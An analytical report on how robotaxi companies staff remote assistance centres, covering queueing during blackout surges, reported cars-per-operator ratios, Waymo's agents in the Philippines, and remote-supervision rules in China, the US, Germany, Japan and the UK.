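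The stoppage affected the whole Chinese industry. In April the authorities suspended new robotaxi licences and called for a safety review, which ended in late June. Some cities had started issuing permits again by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). In Wuhan, the review took hundreds of robotaxis off the streets. A company planning for surges should therefore consider the possible loss of its licence as well as delayed trips.

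### When a stopped car is a hazard

A car that stops lowers its own risk of hitting something but becomes an obstacle for other traffic. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reported incidents, points out that the idea of a minimal risk condition assumes that surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary car. On the ring road in Wuhan, trucks had to avoid cars that had stopped where no driver would expect them.

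Several stopped cars can cause much more trouble than one. Tandon and colleagues describe about ten robotaxis that stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, clustering in the traffic lanes and blocking access to a neighbourhood with narrow streets. In Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over in a storm, as they were designed to, but some partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Choosing a stopping place separately for each car is not enough when many cars need one at once.

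In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith proposes a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In his view, a car that waits for advice by pausing in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4. Level 3 requires a person who is ready to take over. That classification is an awkward fit for a car waiting at a dark signal with nobody in the driver's seat, but the absence of a driver is also why the wait matters so much.

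Tandon and colleagues would rather make the cars better at cooperating with people at the scene. If a car could follow a police officer's hand signals, the officer could wave it away from an ambulance without calling anyone. This would help most in a surge, when the remote centre is slowest. The car would have to recognise who has authority to direct it, which current systems do not do reliably.

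Goodall considers the extreme case, in which a government stops all of a city's automated cars in an emergency. It could jam wireless signals, mark roads as closed on digital maps or put out traffic cones. Passengers could not drive themselves out if the cars had no steering wheels. Goodall estimates that 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment, far more than the 19,072 remote operators estimated earlier for the whole country.

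Even that comparison is generous, because operators work in shifts and only about 5,600 would be on duty during the day. If all of them helped Boston and took five minutes per request, the last car would wait more than two hours. If the government had jammed the signals, the operators could not help.

### How long the last car waits

Waymo had about 70 operators on duty in early 2026. If 1,000 cars asked 70 operators for help at the same moment, and each request took one operator one minute, the operators would handle 70 requests a minute. The last car would wait 14 minutes before anyone looked at its request, and the average wait would be nearly seven minutes.

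Those 70 operators could still be ample on an ordinary day. The invented fleet of 3,000 cars, with one request per car per hour, keeps 50 operators busy on average, so with 70 on duty, fewer than one request in a hundred has to wait. The surge would take more than half an hour to clear, rather than 14 minutes, because the other 2,000 cars continue to send their usual requests.

Requests usually build more gradually in a blackout, because cars reach dark signals at different times and may ask again at the next one. Suppose 500 of the 3,000 cars are in the affected district and each passes a dark signal every two minutes while driving. The other 2,500 still ask once per hour of driving, and all requests go into one queue. The wait then depends on how often cars ask for confirmation at dark signals.

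| Share of dark signals at which a car asks | Driving time between its requests | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 20 minutes | 5 seconds |
| One in five | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| One in two | 4 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Every one | 2 minutes | 11 minutes |

Between one in ten and one in five, the work exceeds what 70 operators can do. The queue then grows until so many cars are standing still that they send fewer new requests. It settles at roughly the waiting time W, in minutes, for which

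500 / (d + 1 + W) + 2,500 / (60 + 1 + W) = 70

where d is the driving time between requests for cars in the blackout. The left side is the number of requests per minute from the two groups of cars, and the right side is the number that operators can answer.

This sharp change may help explain why Waymo's cars could cross dark signals for hours before the system suddenly slowed down. If cars began requesting help at a modestly larger share of junctions, perhaps because of darkness or heavier traffic, the requests could have exceeded the centre's capacity. Waymo has not published the request counts that would show whether this happened.

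### Why large batches need a different rule

The square-root rule for staffing works because independent requests tend to even out, but requests with a common cause do not.

Daw and colleagues analyse a model of this kind of queue in which requests arrive in batches of random size, at times that may be irregular or related to each other. Each request occupies a separate operator for a random length of time. In the system they study, each batch comes from a single car, but they note that the same analysis can apply to disasters.

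Their main result is that when the batches and the number of operators both grow large in the same proportion, the number of requests in the centre behaves like the water level in a reservoir. It jumps when a batch arrives and falls between batches. Mathematicians call this a storage process, and Daw and colleagues use it to calculate the chance that the requests exceed the centre's capacity.

If handling times follow the pattern that Erlang C assumes, the level drains according to

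dx/dt = −min(x, c) / h

Here x is the number of requests in the centre and c is the number of operators, both divided by the typical batch size, and h is the average handling time. While there is a queue, x is greater than c, so x falls at a constant rate of c/h. Once the queue has gone, x falls more slowly because some operators are idle.

If 1,000 requests arrive at once and 70 operators each take one minute per request, 930 requests have to wait at first. The queue disappears after 930/70, or about 13 minutes. A batch of 2,000 requests with 140 operators takes the same time. Clearing a surge twice as large in the same time therefore requires twice as many operators, however large the company is.

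A rare surge also hardly affects the averages that planners normally use. If 1,000 cars ask for help at once, once a year, they add 1,000 minutes of work to the year's 525,600. The average load rises by 0.002 operators, so a formula based on the average would not increase staffing. Daw and colleagues likewise caution against using a bell curve when batches arrive infrequently.

A company should choose the largest surge it wants to handle and the longest acceptable wait for an answer. The number of operators needed is the number of requests multiplied by the handling time per request, divided by the longest acceptable wait. To answer 1,000 one-minute requests within two minutes, the company needs 500 operators, plus those needed for ordinary requests.

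### What a company can do about a surge

The next table applies several remedies to the invented blackout, starting from the case in which cars ask at every second dark signal.

| Remedy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 minutes |
| Add 30 operators to the 70 on duty | 3 minutes |
| Take half of the 500 affected cars off the road | 3 minutes |
| Tell the cars about the blackout, so that they ask at one signal in ten | 5 seconds |

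#### Reserve staff

Raising the number of operators on duty from 70 to 500 would add about $113 million a year in costs at $30 an hour, and the extra 430 would have almost nothing to do on most days. A company can save much of this by keeping people on call instead. Confirming that a junction is safe to cross is a narrow task, so office staff could train for that one type of request and help in a blackout.

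But on-call staff need time to log in. In San Francisco, Waymo had about five hours between when the first traffic signals went dark and the surge in requests, which would have been enough time for them to do so. The stoppage in Wuhan seems to have come without warning. A company therefore needs some people who can start immediately, and a separate reserve to answer calls from the emergency services.

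#### Moving work between centres

Waymo automatically reassigns work among its four centres, which protects it against a local disruption such as a fire alarm in Arizona. This helps little in a surge if agents at all four centres are already answering requests from the same pool.

Sharing the work across cities can also spread the delay. In the invented blackout, cars in unaffected cities wait 9.5 minutes too, because their requests join the same queue. The company could reserve some operators for those cities, but the cars in the blackout would then wait longer. Motional had only one centre when it wrote to Senator Markey, so it could not move work to another.

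#### Putting fewer cars on the road

Zoox told Senator Markey in a letter in early 2026 that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time. If necessary, it makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers sessions to another centre. Reducing availability is attractive because it prevents requests that would take up an operator's time.

Taking cars off the road is slow if they are already carrying passengers, because they have to finish their trips or find somewhere to let people out. Empty cars still have to park or return to the depot, and they may pass more dark traffic signals on the way. The depot can also lose power, as happened to Waymo. In the hypothetical blackout, the company would have to cut the number of affected cars from 500 to about 145 before the lasting queue disappeared.

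A company should therefore start restricting service before the queue is long. It could stop accepting trips into the affected district while letting cars already there finish, then suspend the service if requests for help kept rising. This leaves some people without transport in an emergency, but they can make other plans, unlike a passenger in a stopped car.

#### Acting on a known common cause

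If the company knows that a whole district has no power, its cars no longer need to request confirmation at each signal. This is by far the most effective remedy in the table. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the traffic jams could have been resolved if the cars had been able to proceed without the extra confirmation.

But the confirmations were there to catch mistakes. A signal may look dark because glare or a parked truck hides its lights, while cross traffic has a green light. A car that uses blackout data may too readily treat this signal as failed. The outage map must also be detailed and current, since one side of a street may have power when the other does not, and power returns at different times.

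Requests from Waymo's own cars trigger its alert, so some cars have to encounter the problem first. Information from the power company or the city could give an earlier warning. San Francisco's emergency and fire departments asked Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" notices to its software, but Cooper would not commit to this at the hearing. The connection would be useful because the notices could cover fires and floods as well as blackouts.

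#### Ranking the requests

Ranking software, such as the agent KDDI planned to test, can put the most urgent cars first. Suppose 20 cars in the burst of 1,000 requests are blocking emergency vehicles. Without extra staff, operators could answer all 20 in the first minute and delay the others by only about 17 seconds on average.

The software needs information about which cars to help first. A fire truck may be approaching from a street the car cannot see, and in San Francisco the people who knew this were on hold. A dispatcher's report should therefore move a car to the front of the queue automatically, without waiting for an agent to answer the telephone.

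Cars can also block each other. Smith noticed robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. If car A is blocking car B, answering B first doesn't help, however urgent its request is. The software should therefore consider all the stuck cars together and look for the one whose movement would free the most others. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays much worse than a staff shortage alone would.

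### An automated first tier in a surge

An automated first tier can answer many requests at once, so it helps more in a surge than on an ordinary day. If it resolved 80% of the requests about dark signals in the hypothetical blackout, human operators would receive only as many requests as if the cars had asked for help at one dark signal in ten. The average wait would fall from 9.5 minutes to about five seconds.

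The software still needs enough computers. At FleetAgent's speed of 4.4 seconds per message, ten chips, each handling one message at a time, would take more than seven minutes to assess 1,000 cars. Renting more chips is easier than finding more operators, but the company has to arrange it in advance. A phone network fault would also cut the cars off from both the software and the staff.

The ordinary closure rate may be a poor guide to what happens in a surge. A rate of 80% on a normal day is an average over blocked lanes, delivery vans and many other cases. In a blackout, most requests concern the same problem. The software may handle nearly all of them, or almost none if it is too uncertain about junctions where the traffic lights are out.

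The second outcome could be worse than having no first tier. In the earlier staffing example, the company cut its operators from 58 to 36 because software closed most of the requests. If the software then escalated all 1,000 requests in a burst, the last car would wait 27 minutes, compared with 17 minutes under the original staffing. A company that cuts its staff this way should keep former operators on call and test what happens when the software suddenly stops closing any requests.

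#### The same mistake in every car

Software can also answer every request wrongly with high confidence. During the San Francisco blackout, police officers directed traffic at some junctions. Suppose a program had learned to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but did not recognise the officers. It would give the wrong answer at every junction with an officer, and could send dozens of cars forward against the officers' directions within seconds.

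Human operators can make this mistake too, especially if they have the same poor instructions. But each operator answers one car at a time, and some will probably notice the officer and tell a supervisor. Because people answer slowly, the company also has time to stop a bad answer from spreading.

The company can keep some of that protection by having people check a sample first. Suppose 1,000 similar requests arrive and officers are directing traffic at a tenth of the junctions. If operators check 50 randomly chosen answers before the software sends the rest, they have a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one of those junctions. With 70 operators, this delays the other cars by about a minute.

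If the operators find a mistake, they should be able to stop the software from answering that type of request everywhere. They could then let it resume only at junctions where it can confirm that no officer is present, and handle the other requests themselves. A sample of 50 would probably miss a mistake that affects one junction in 1,000, so the car still has to check for crossing traffic before it moves.

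## The ratios companies report and the rules regulators set

Most figures for cars per remote operator come from investor calls or letters to politicians, and companies count cars and people differently. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, Waymo said it had over 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty at any given time. The newsletter AV Market Strategist, as reprinted by Human Progress, divided the first number by the second to get 43 cars per agent. Waymo has not published a ratio, and in the same letter it classed operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential.

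WeRide told investors in March 2026 that it had 40 vehicles per operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, according to *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a summary of the same newsletter in the Swedish trade publication Elektroniktidningen. Pony AI's last clear figure, 20 vehicles per operator, is from early 2025. Cruise told CNBC in 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

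| Company | Date | Cars per person | What the figure counts | Achieved or target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | February 2026 | 43 | Whole fleet; agents on duty | Outsiders' calculation from Waymo's numbers | Human Progress |
| WeRide | 2025 | 40 | Vehicles and operators, without further definition | Achieved, by the company's account | Elektroniktidningen |
| WeRide, Saudi Arabia | Early 2026 | 3 | Vehicles and operators | Current practice | Elektroniktidningen |
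| Pony AI | First quarter of 2025 | 20 | Vehicles that one assistant can monitor | Achieved, by the company's account | Human Progress |
| Pony AI | End of 2025 | 30 | Vehicles that one assistant can monitor | Target | Human Progress |
| Cruise | 2023 | 15 to 20 | Driverless cars; remote assistants | Achieved, by the company's account | Cruise, to CNBC |

There seems to be no recent company figure for Baidu's Apollo Go. Tesla and Zoox gave the senator no ratio either.

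### Why 43 overstates the load

A fleet count includes cars that don't need help getting past a blocked lane because they are charging, waiting for a cleaner or parked for lack of demand. Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week in February, or about 23,800 miles an hour on average. If a car in service averages 15 miles per hour, including stops, then about 1,590 cars were in service on average, or 23 per agent.

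The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. At 10 miles per hour there would be 34 moving cars per agent, and at 20 there would be 17. On a Friday evening, most of the fleet may be out, and the ratio could come close to 43 unless Waymo puts more agents on duty. Before dawn it may be far below 23. Dividing the miles and paid trips by the number of agents requires no assumption about speed, and gives about 340 miles of driving and 34 paid trips an hour for each agent on duty.

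The count of 70 people also includes the Event Response Team, according to a Waymo blog post quoted in Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. If ten of the 70 were dealing with collisions and towing instead of advising cars, the other 60 would have about 26 moving cars each.

The AV Market Strategist concludes from the 70 agents that Waymo's cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking anyone. Seventy people can't steer 1,590 cars, so the popular suspicion that the cars are really under remote control is wrong. But the staffing figures are much weaker evidence of how often the cars need help. At any moment, agents could be attending to 70 of the moving cars, or 4.4%. Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time, by Vogt's account. Waymo's staff could therefore have supported a fleet that needed as much help as Cruise's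 did, though with little spare capacity if the need reached 4%.

If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could give one answer for every 2.8 miles the fleet drove. The true rate is probably much lower, because agents need idle time and Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen, but we can't calculate it from the staffing figure alone.

The figure is also out of date. Updating it would require a new count of agents, since Waymo told the senator that it adjusts staffing as the request rate changes. It would therefore be misleading to divide Herger's October count of 4,000 to 4,500 cars by February's 70 agents, which gives 57 to 64 cars per agent.

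### WeRide, Pony AI and Cruise

WeRide's average of 40 cars per operator is hard to reconcile with its ratio of three in Saudi Arabia. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, 40 of them in a country where it needs one operator for every three cars. If the other 960 have one operator for every 40, the company needs 24 operators for them and about 13 for the 40 cars abroad, which gives an overall ratio of about 27 cars per operator. WeRide may therefore be quoting its ratio for established Chinese cities, or it may have very few cars in Saudi Arabia.

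Elektroniktidningen treats cars per operator as a measure of how mature the technology is, but notes that WeRide and Waymo drive in different places and surely differ in many details. The ratio rises when the software improves, but it also rises, without any improvement in the cars, when the fleet grows or a regulator agrees to fewer staff. All three could have contributed to WeRide's fourfold increase in a year.

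Pony AI's figure of 20 is the number of vehicles that the company says one assistant can effectively monitor. It doesn't show how many cars were in service or how many people were on duty. In mid-2025 Pony AI was confident of reaching 30 by the end of the year. Yet Elektroniktidningen's report on the March 2026 calls still gave the figure as 20, and the transcript of Pony AI's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), held in May, contains no ratio. The company may have missed the target, or it may have reached it without saying so.

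The silence is a little surprising, because Pony AI's finance chief, Wang Haojun, had called the remote assistance ratio one of the keys to running Level 4 cars at scale. In Wallstreetcn's *The Other Side of Pony AI's Commercialization Push* (2026), Wang dismisses the older measure, miles per intervention, as irrelevant once there is no driver in the car to intervene. His point holds for safety drivers who grab the wheel, but less so for remote assistants, who do intervene in a sense. Miles per human answer would be more informative to an investor than the ratio, because a company can raise its ratio by making passengers wait longer but can't raise its miles per answer that way.

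Pony AI's figures may soon be harder to interpret, because the company plans to use the same remote assistants for its driverless light trucks as for its taxis. It expects to begin running the trucks at scale in early 2027. A truck on a fixed night route may need less help than a taxi that stops wherever a customer is standing, so adding trucks could raise the combined ratio even if the taxis need as much help as before.

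The ratio of cars to remote assistants can leave out most of the people who support a fleet. Cruise had 15 to 20 cars per assistant and each car needed help 2 to 4% of the time, so an assistant would have been busy for a plausible 30 to 80% of a shift. But The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 workers for every car, counting everyone who supported the fleet, most of whom were not remote assistants. Pony AI also keeps rescue staff on the ground who are supposed to reach a troubled car within minutes. An investor who looks only at the remote centre will miss the cost of these workers.

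### The rate that all seven companies withheld

Knowing how often a person has to help would settle most of these doubts. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked all seven companies for this figure, but none provided it, though they did not all give the same reason.

Waymo, whose letter is the most explicit, tracks requests by city, time of day and mileage. It regards the figures as trade secrets because they would show rivals how fast its engineering is progressing and how it plans to grow. May Mobility also claimed confidentiality, and added that its rate changes constantly and that companies have no common definition, so published numbers could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial secrets. Aurora said only that the frequency varies. Tesla skipped the question and said some answers would reveal trade secrets. Motional and Zoox described how their assistance works without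 saying how often their cars use it.

Some of this is reasonable, because a competitor could see from a table of requests by city and type where Waymo's software is weak. An annual average for the whole country would reveal far less, especially if Waymo published it a year late. WeRide and Pony AI have announced their staffing ratios to investors, and rivals can see those announcements too, so disclosing a ratio alone seems unlikely to do serious damage.

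May Mobility is right that the numbers are not comparable today, since some cars send requests for human help much earlier than others, but a regulator can fix this by defining what to count. Nuro's security argument is weaker. Details of a network connection could help an attacker, but the number of requests humans answer per thousand miles probably would not.

The senator's office argues that companies which advertise the safety of removing human drivers should tell the public how much they still rely on people. It is most worried about Tesla, whose staff can drive the cars remotely and whose "Full Self-Driving" product for private owners needs constant supervision. These are good reasons for disclosure, but the office goes too far in treating the rate as a guide to a car's "true level of autonomy". Under the SAE definitions, a car that requests advice every mile would be expensive, but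 it can still be at Level 4 if it does all the driving and can reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

If companies had to publish only the rate of requests, they would also have a reason to suppress useful ones, which is Koopman's objection to counting requests. They would need to publish figures on wrong answers and long waits as well.

Several companies left open other ways of sharing the data. Waymo objected to sharing it in a letter that might become public "without legal assurance of proper protections". Aurora offered a private briefing, and Tesla offered to discuss other channels. A regulator could therefore require the detailed figures in confidence and publish a delayed summary. Waymo and Zoox already accept more embarrassing disclosures than a request rate, since they don't claim confidentiality for the crash descriptions that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration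 publishes.

### Waymo's agents in the Philippines

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some of the people who advise its cars work in the Philippines, but he could not say how many. The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026) quotes Senator Markey's reply, "Having people overseas influencing American vehicles is a safety issue". He mentioned delayed information, unfamiliar roads and the risk of cyberattack. He also objected to companies automating driving jobs while using cheaper labour abroad. Two weeks later Waymo wrote that about half its agents are in two Philippine cities and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

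The letters and the office's follow-up questions show how unusual this is.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Driving licence | Other conditions for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Five years of driving history |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | Experience of remote operations |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | About 60 days of training |
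| Nuro | United States | US | Regular drug tests |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US, held for at least three years | Clean record throughout employment |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | US or Philippine | Five years with a clean record; tests of colour vision and spatial recognition |
| Zoox | United States | Valid licence | Computer and communication skills |

Waymo's overseas agents also need upper-intermediate English (B2 on the European language scale). They work for outside vendors under Waymo's supervision and receive training in American road rules. Every three months, Waymo randomly tests 45% of its agents for drugs and alcohol.

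The argument about delay is the weakest one against this arrangement, because the extra distance adds about a tenth of a second each way to an exchange that takes several seconds. The argument about licences is stronger, because a Philippine driving test is unlikely to cover what an American driver must do when a school bus extends its stop arm. But an American licence doesn't guarantee a right answer either, since the agent who answered "No" about the school bus in Austin was in Michigan.

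A test on the exact decision an agent has to make would be a better safeguard. Waymo has such tests, but it writes them itself. If regulators set or inspected them, the country that issued an agent's driving licence would matter much less. Motional's licence exceptions also support testing the skill directly, since someone who can't get a licence because of a physical disability may still be very good at reading a street scene.

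Location matters more after something has gone wrong. An American investigator can call in an agent in Michigan for an interview and seize office records there, but in Manila would depend on Waymo, its vendor and perhaps the Philippine authorities. The senator's office also notes that foreign data protection laws may apply to an overseas centre. Both problems could make a wrong answer harder to investigate, though neither makes one more likely.

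Waymo says it chose the arrangement because it wants a mix of local and international staff as it expands around the world. Time zones offer another advantage, which its letter doesn't mention. When it is 3 am in San Francisco in winter, it is 7 pm in Manila, so an overseas centre could cover the American night with people who would normally be awake. Tired agents are probably a bigger danger than a tenth of a second of delay. Pay must also be a factor, although Waymo doesn't give wages for either country.

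Waymo cites a 2025 audit by the German certification company TÜV SÜD as evidence that the system works. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that the company's policies and practices matched the AVSC best practice and that its agents were assisting rather than driving. The audit is useful because few companies let outsiders in, but the AVSC is an industry body, so Waymo was judged against its own industry's standard. An audit of training and procedures also doesn't measure how often agents are wrong.

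### Where the Chinese limit of three cars comes from

Human Progress also claims that regulators in China long required about one remote operator for every three cars, partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, and have since relaxed the rule. The newsletter doesn't name the rule.

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (21 November 2023) generally call for a safety officer in the vehicle. Fully driverless taxis may instead use remote safety officers in areas that a city designates, with at least one officer for every three cars. The guidelines also cover buses and trucks, according to China Daily's *Guideline unveiled to make public use of autonomous driving vehicles safer* (2023).

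The newsletter's word "mandated" is a bit too strong, because these are trial guidelines from a ministry and cities decide which driverless services to allow. The guidelines concern road safety, and the link to taxi drivers' jobs is the newsletter's interpretation. That interpretation may well be right, since fleets that need many staff grow more slowly, but the guidelines are not evidence for it.

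It is less clear whether the limit has been lifted. Pony AI's ratio of 20 and WeRide's of 40 would both exceed it if the companies were counting remote safety officers as the ministry defines them. Cities may have allowed them to use fewer. The companies may also employ remote safety officers to satisfy the regulator but count only "remote assistants" in the ratios they give investors. The newsletter cites no document repealing the limit, and the companies' ratios alone are not enough to establish which explanation is correct.

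Two Chinese industry associations have also worked on standards for the people in this job. The China Road Traffic Safety Association (2025) replaced its 2023 standard on the competence, training and assessment of staff who keep automated vehicles safe. The China Communications and Transportation Association (2025) published drafting notes for a standard on how remote safety officers for robotaxis should work. Such standards are voluntary unless an authority or a contract adopts them.

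City permits probably matter more to a company than either. According to Báo Mới's Vietnamese report *Các hãng taxi tự lái Trung Quốc tăng số lượng phương tiện*, approval to run a car model in Guangzhou covers a particular area and number of vehicles, and the same model may need fresh approval elsewhere. Some cities open a large area but issue few number plates. A company with ten cars spread across such an area still needs staff at many points to reach a stranded car within minutes, so a high ratio of cars to remote operators would save it little.

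China's mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires them to drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person and sets rules for how a car reaches a minimal risk condition. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* describes tests of the vehicles and their makers but mentions no ratio of operators to cars. The government has also drafted changes to the road traffic law that cover self-driving vehicles. WeRide's chief executive, Han Xu, wants regulators to follow aviation's example and adjust how closely they supervise each company according to its safety results.

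### What a fixed ratio does

A limit of three cars per person removes most of the reason for an automated first tier. The hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 remote officers on duty, compared with 58 by the queue calculation. If software settled 80% of the requests, the calculated number would fall to 36, but the law would still require 1,000. The software might shorten waits, but it would not reduce the salary bill.

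Those 1,000 officers would, however, be very useful in an emergency. If 1,000 cars asked for help at once and each request took a minute, every car would get an answer within the first minute. With 70 operators, the last car would wait 14 minutes. The company would pay about $10 per car-hour for this protection every day.

A regulator could get some of the protection at lower cost by setting a maximum wait and testing whether companies meet it in a simulated surge. A company could then meet the limit by adding operators, improving its software or taking cars off the road. This would be a better rule than a ratio because it limits the waits that harm passengers and leave cars blocking ambulances. However, it relies on companies to record waiting times honestly, while an inspector can check a ratio by counting the operators on duty.

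### The United States

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance, so no federal rule sets the number of operators, their qualifications, how fast they must respond or which country they work in. The office wants policymakers to set safety benchmarks before the companies grow further, with stricter requirements for cars that have no safety driver, but it doesn't propose a ratio of operators to cars. Waymo wants Congress to pass a national framework for automated vehicles.

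Federal regulators already have some influence. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which is how Tesla's crashes under remote control became public. Zoox's robotaxi was the first American-made vehicle to receive a particular kind of demonstration exemption from the agency, and Zoox must meet conditions on training and reporting. The exemption expressly allows remote guidance, which Zoox describes as the work of trained people, so the company would be wise to ask NHTSA before giving that job to software.

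California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses the cars, goes further and requires training for remote operators in driverless tests. Zoox says it trains its staff to meet that rule, and Nuro says the department reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. The testing rules that applied when the companies wrote define a remote operator as a natural person with the right class of licence. That definition excludes software, but it doesn't obviously stop software from answering a request while a qualified person is on duty.

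Rules that the department drafted in 2025 give companies 30 seconds to answer a call from emergency officials. San Francisco's dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes during the blackout. The limit doesn't cover requests from cars, so a company could meet it and still leave a car waiting at a dark signal for ten minutes.

The California Public Utilities Commission's "stoppage event", a stop of two minutes or more, is probably the closest thing to a public measure of how much robotaxis depend on remote staff. It excludes every request that an agent answers quickly, even when the answer is wrong, such as a wrong answer about a school bus.

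### Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom

Germany has the clearest rule on whether software could act as the supervisor. Its Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas, requires a "technical supervisor", defined as a natural person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, suggest possible manoeuvres and send the supervisor the data needed to decide. The car must still refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger someone.

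This is almost exactly the blocked-lane example. Under German law, software at the remote centre could rank the waiting cars or describe the scene, but a person would have to approve driving onto the shoulder. A company might argue that the answering program is part of the car's approved driving system, even though it runs on a distant server. Even then, the manoeuvre that breaks the rule would need human approval.

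The Act doesn't specify how many cars one supervisor may oversee and doesn't require continuous watching. After a car has stopped in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay, but the Act sets no limit in seconds. The ordinance that followed in 2022 required a driving licence and technical training at about the level of an engineer or a state-certified technician, more than any of the seven American companies told the senator it requires.

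Japan requires a designated supervisor, according to マイナビニュース's report on KDDI. This doesn't seem to mean one supervisor per vehicle, since KDDI plans to have one person supervise many. But the legal duty still rests on a particular person. An agent that ranks and recommends, like KDDI's, can work under this rule, while a program that settles cases alone would leave the supervisor answerable for decisions nobody had seen.

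Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, when nobody in the car is responsible for it, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The operator can be a company, so the Act doesn't by itself require a person to make each response. Later regulations will set the detailed requirements and could include this one. The government has planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

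| Place | Fixed ratio | Response time | Could software answer without a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | No | No | No general rule against it |
| California | No | 30 seconds for emergency officials' calls, in rules drafted in 2025 | Unclear; the remote operator in driverless tests must be a person |
| Germany | No | Contact with passengers "without delay" after a stop | Not to approve a manoeuvre that breaks a traffic rule |
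| Japan | None known | None known | Doubtful, because a designated supervisor handles abnormal events |
| United Kingdom | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |
| China | One person per three cars in the 2023 trial guidelines | None known | Possibly, but it would not count towards the ratio |

A company that wants one design for all these markets would have to build it for Germany, with software that prepares the case and a person who approves it. It could then let the software answer low-risk questions where the law allows. This would limit the savings, since a person would still be needed whenever a car has to break a traffic rule, and those are often the cases that leave a car stuck.
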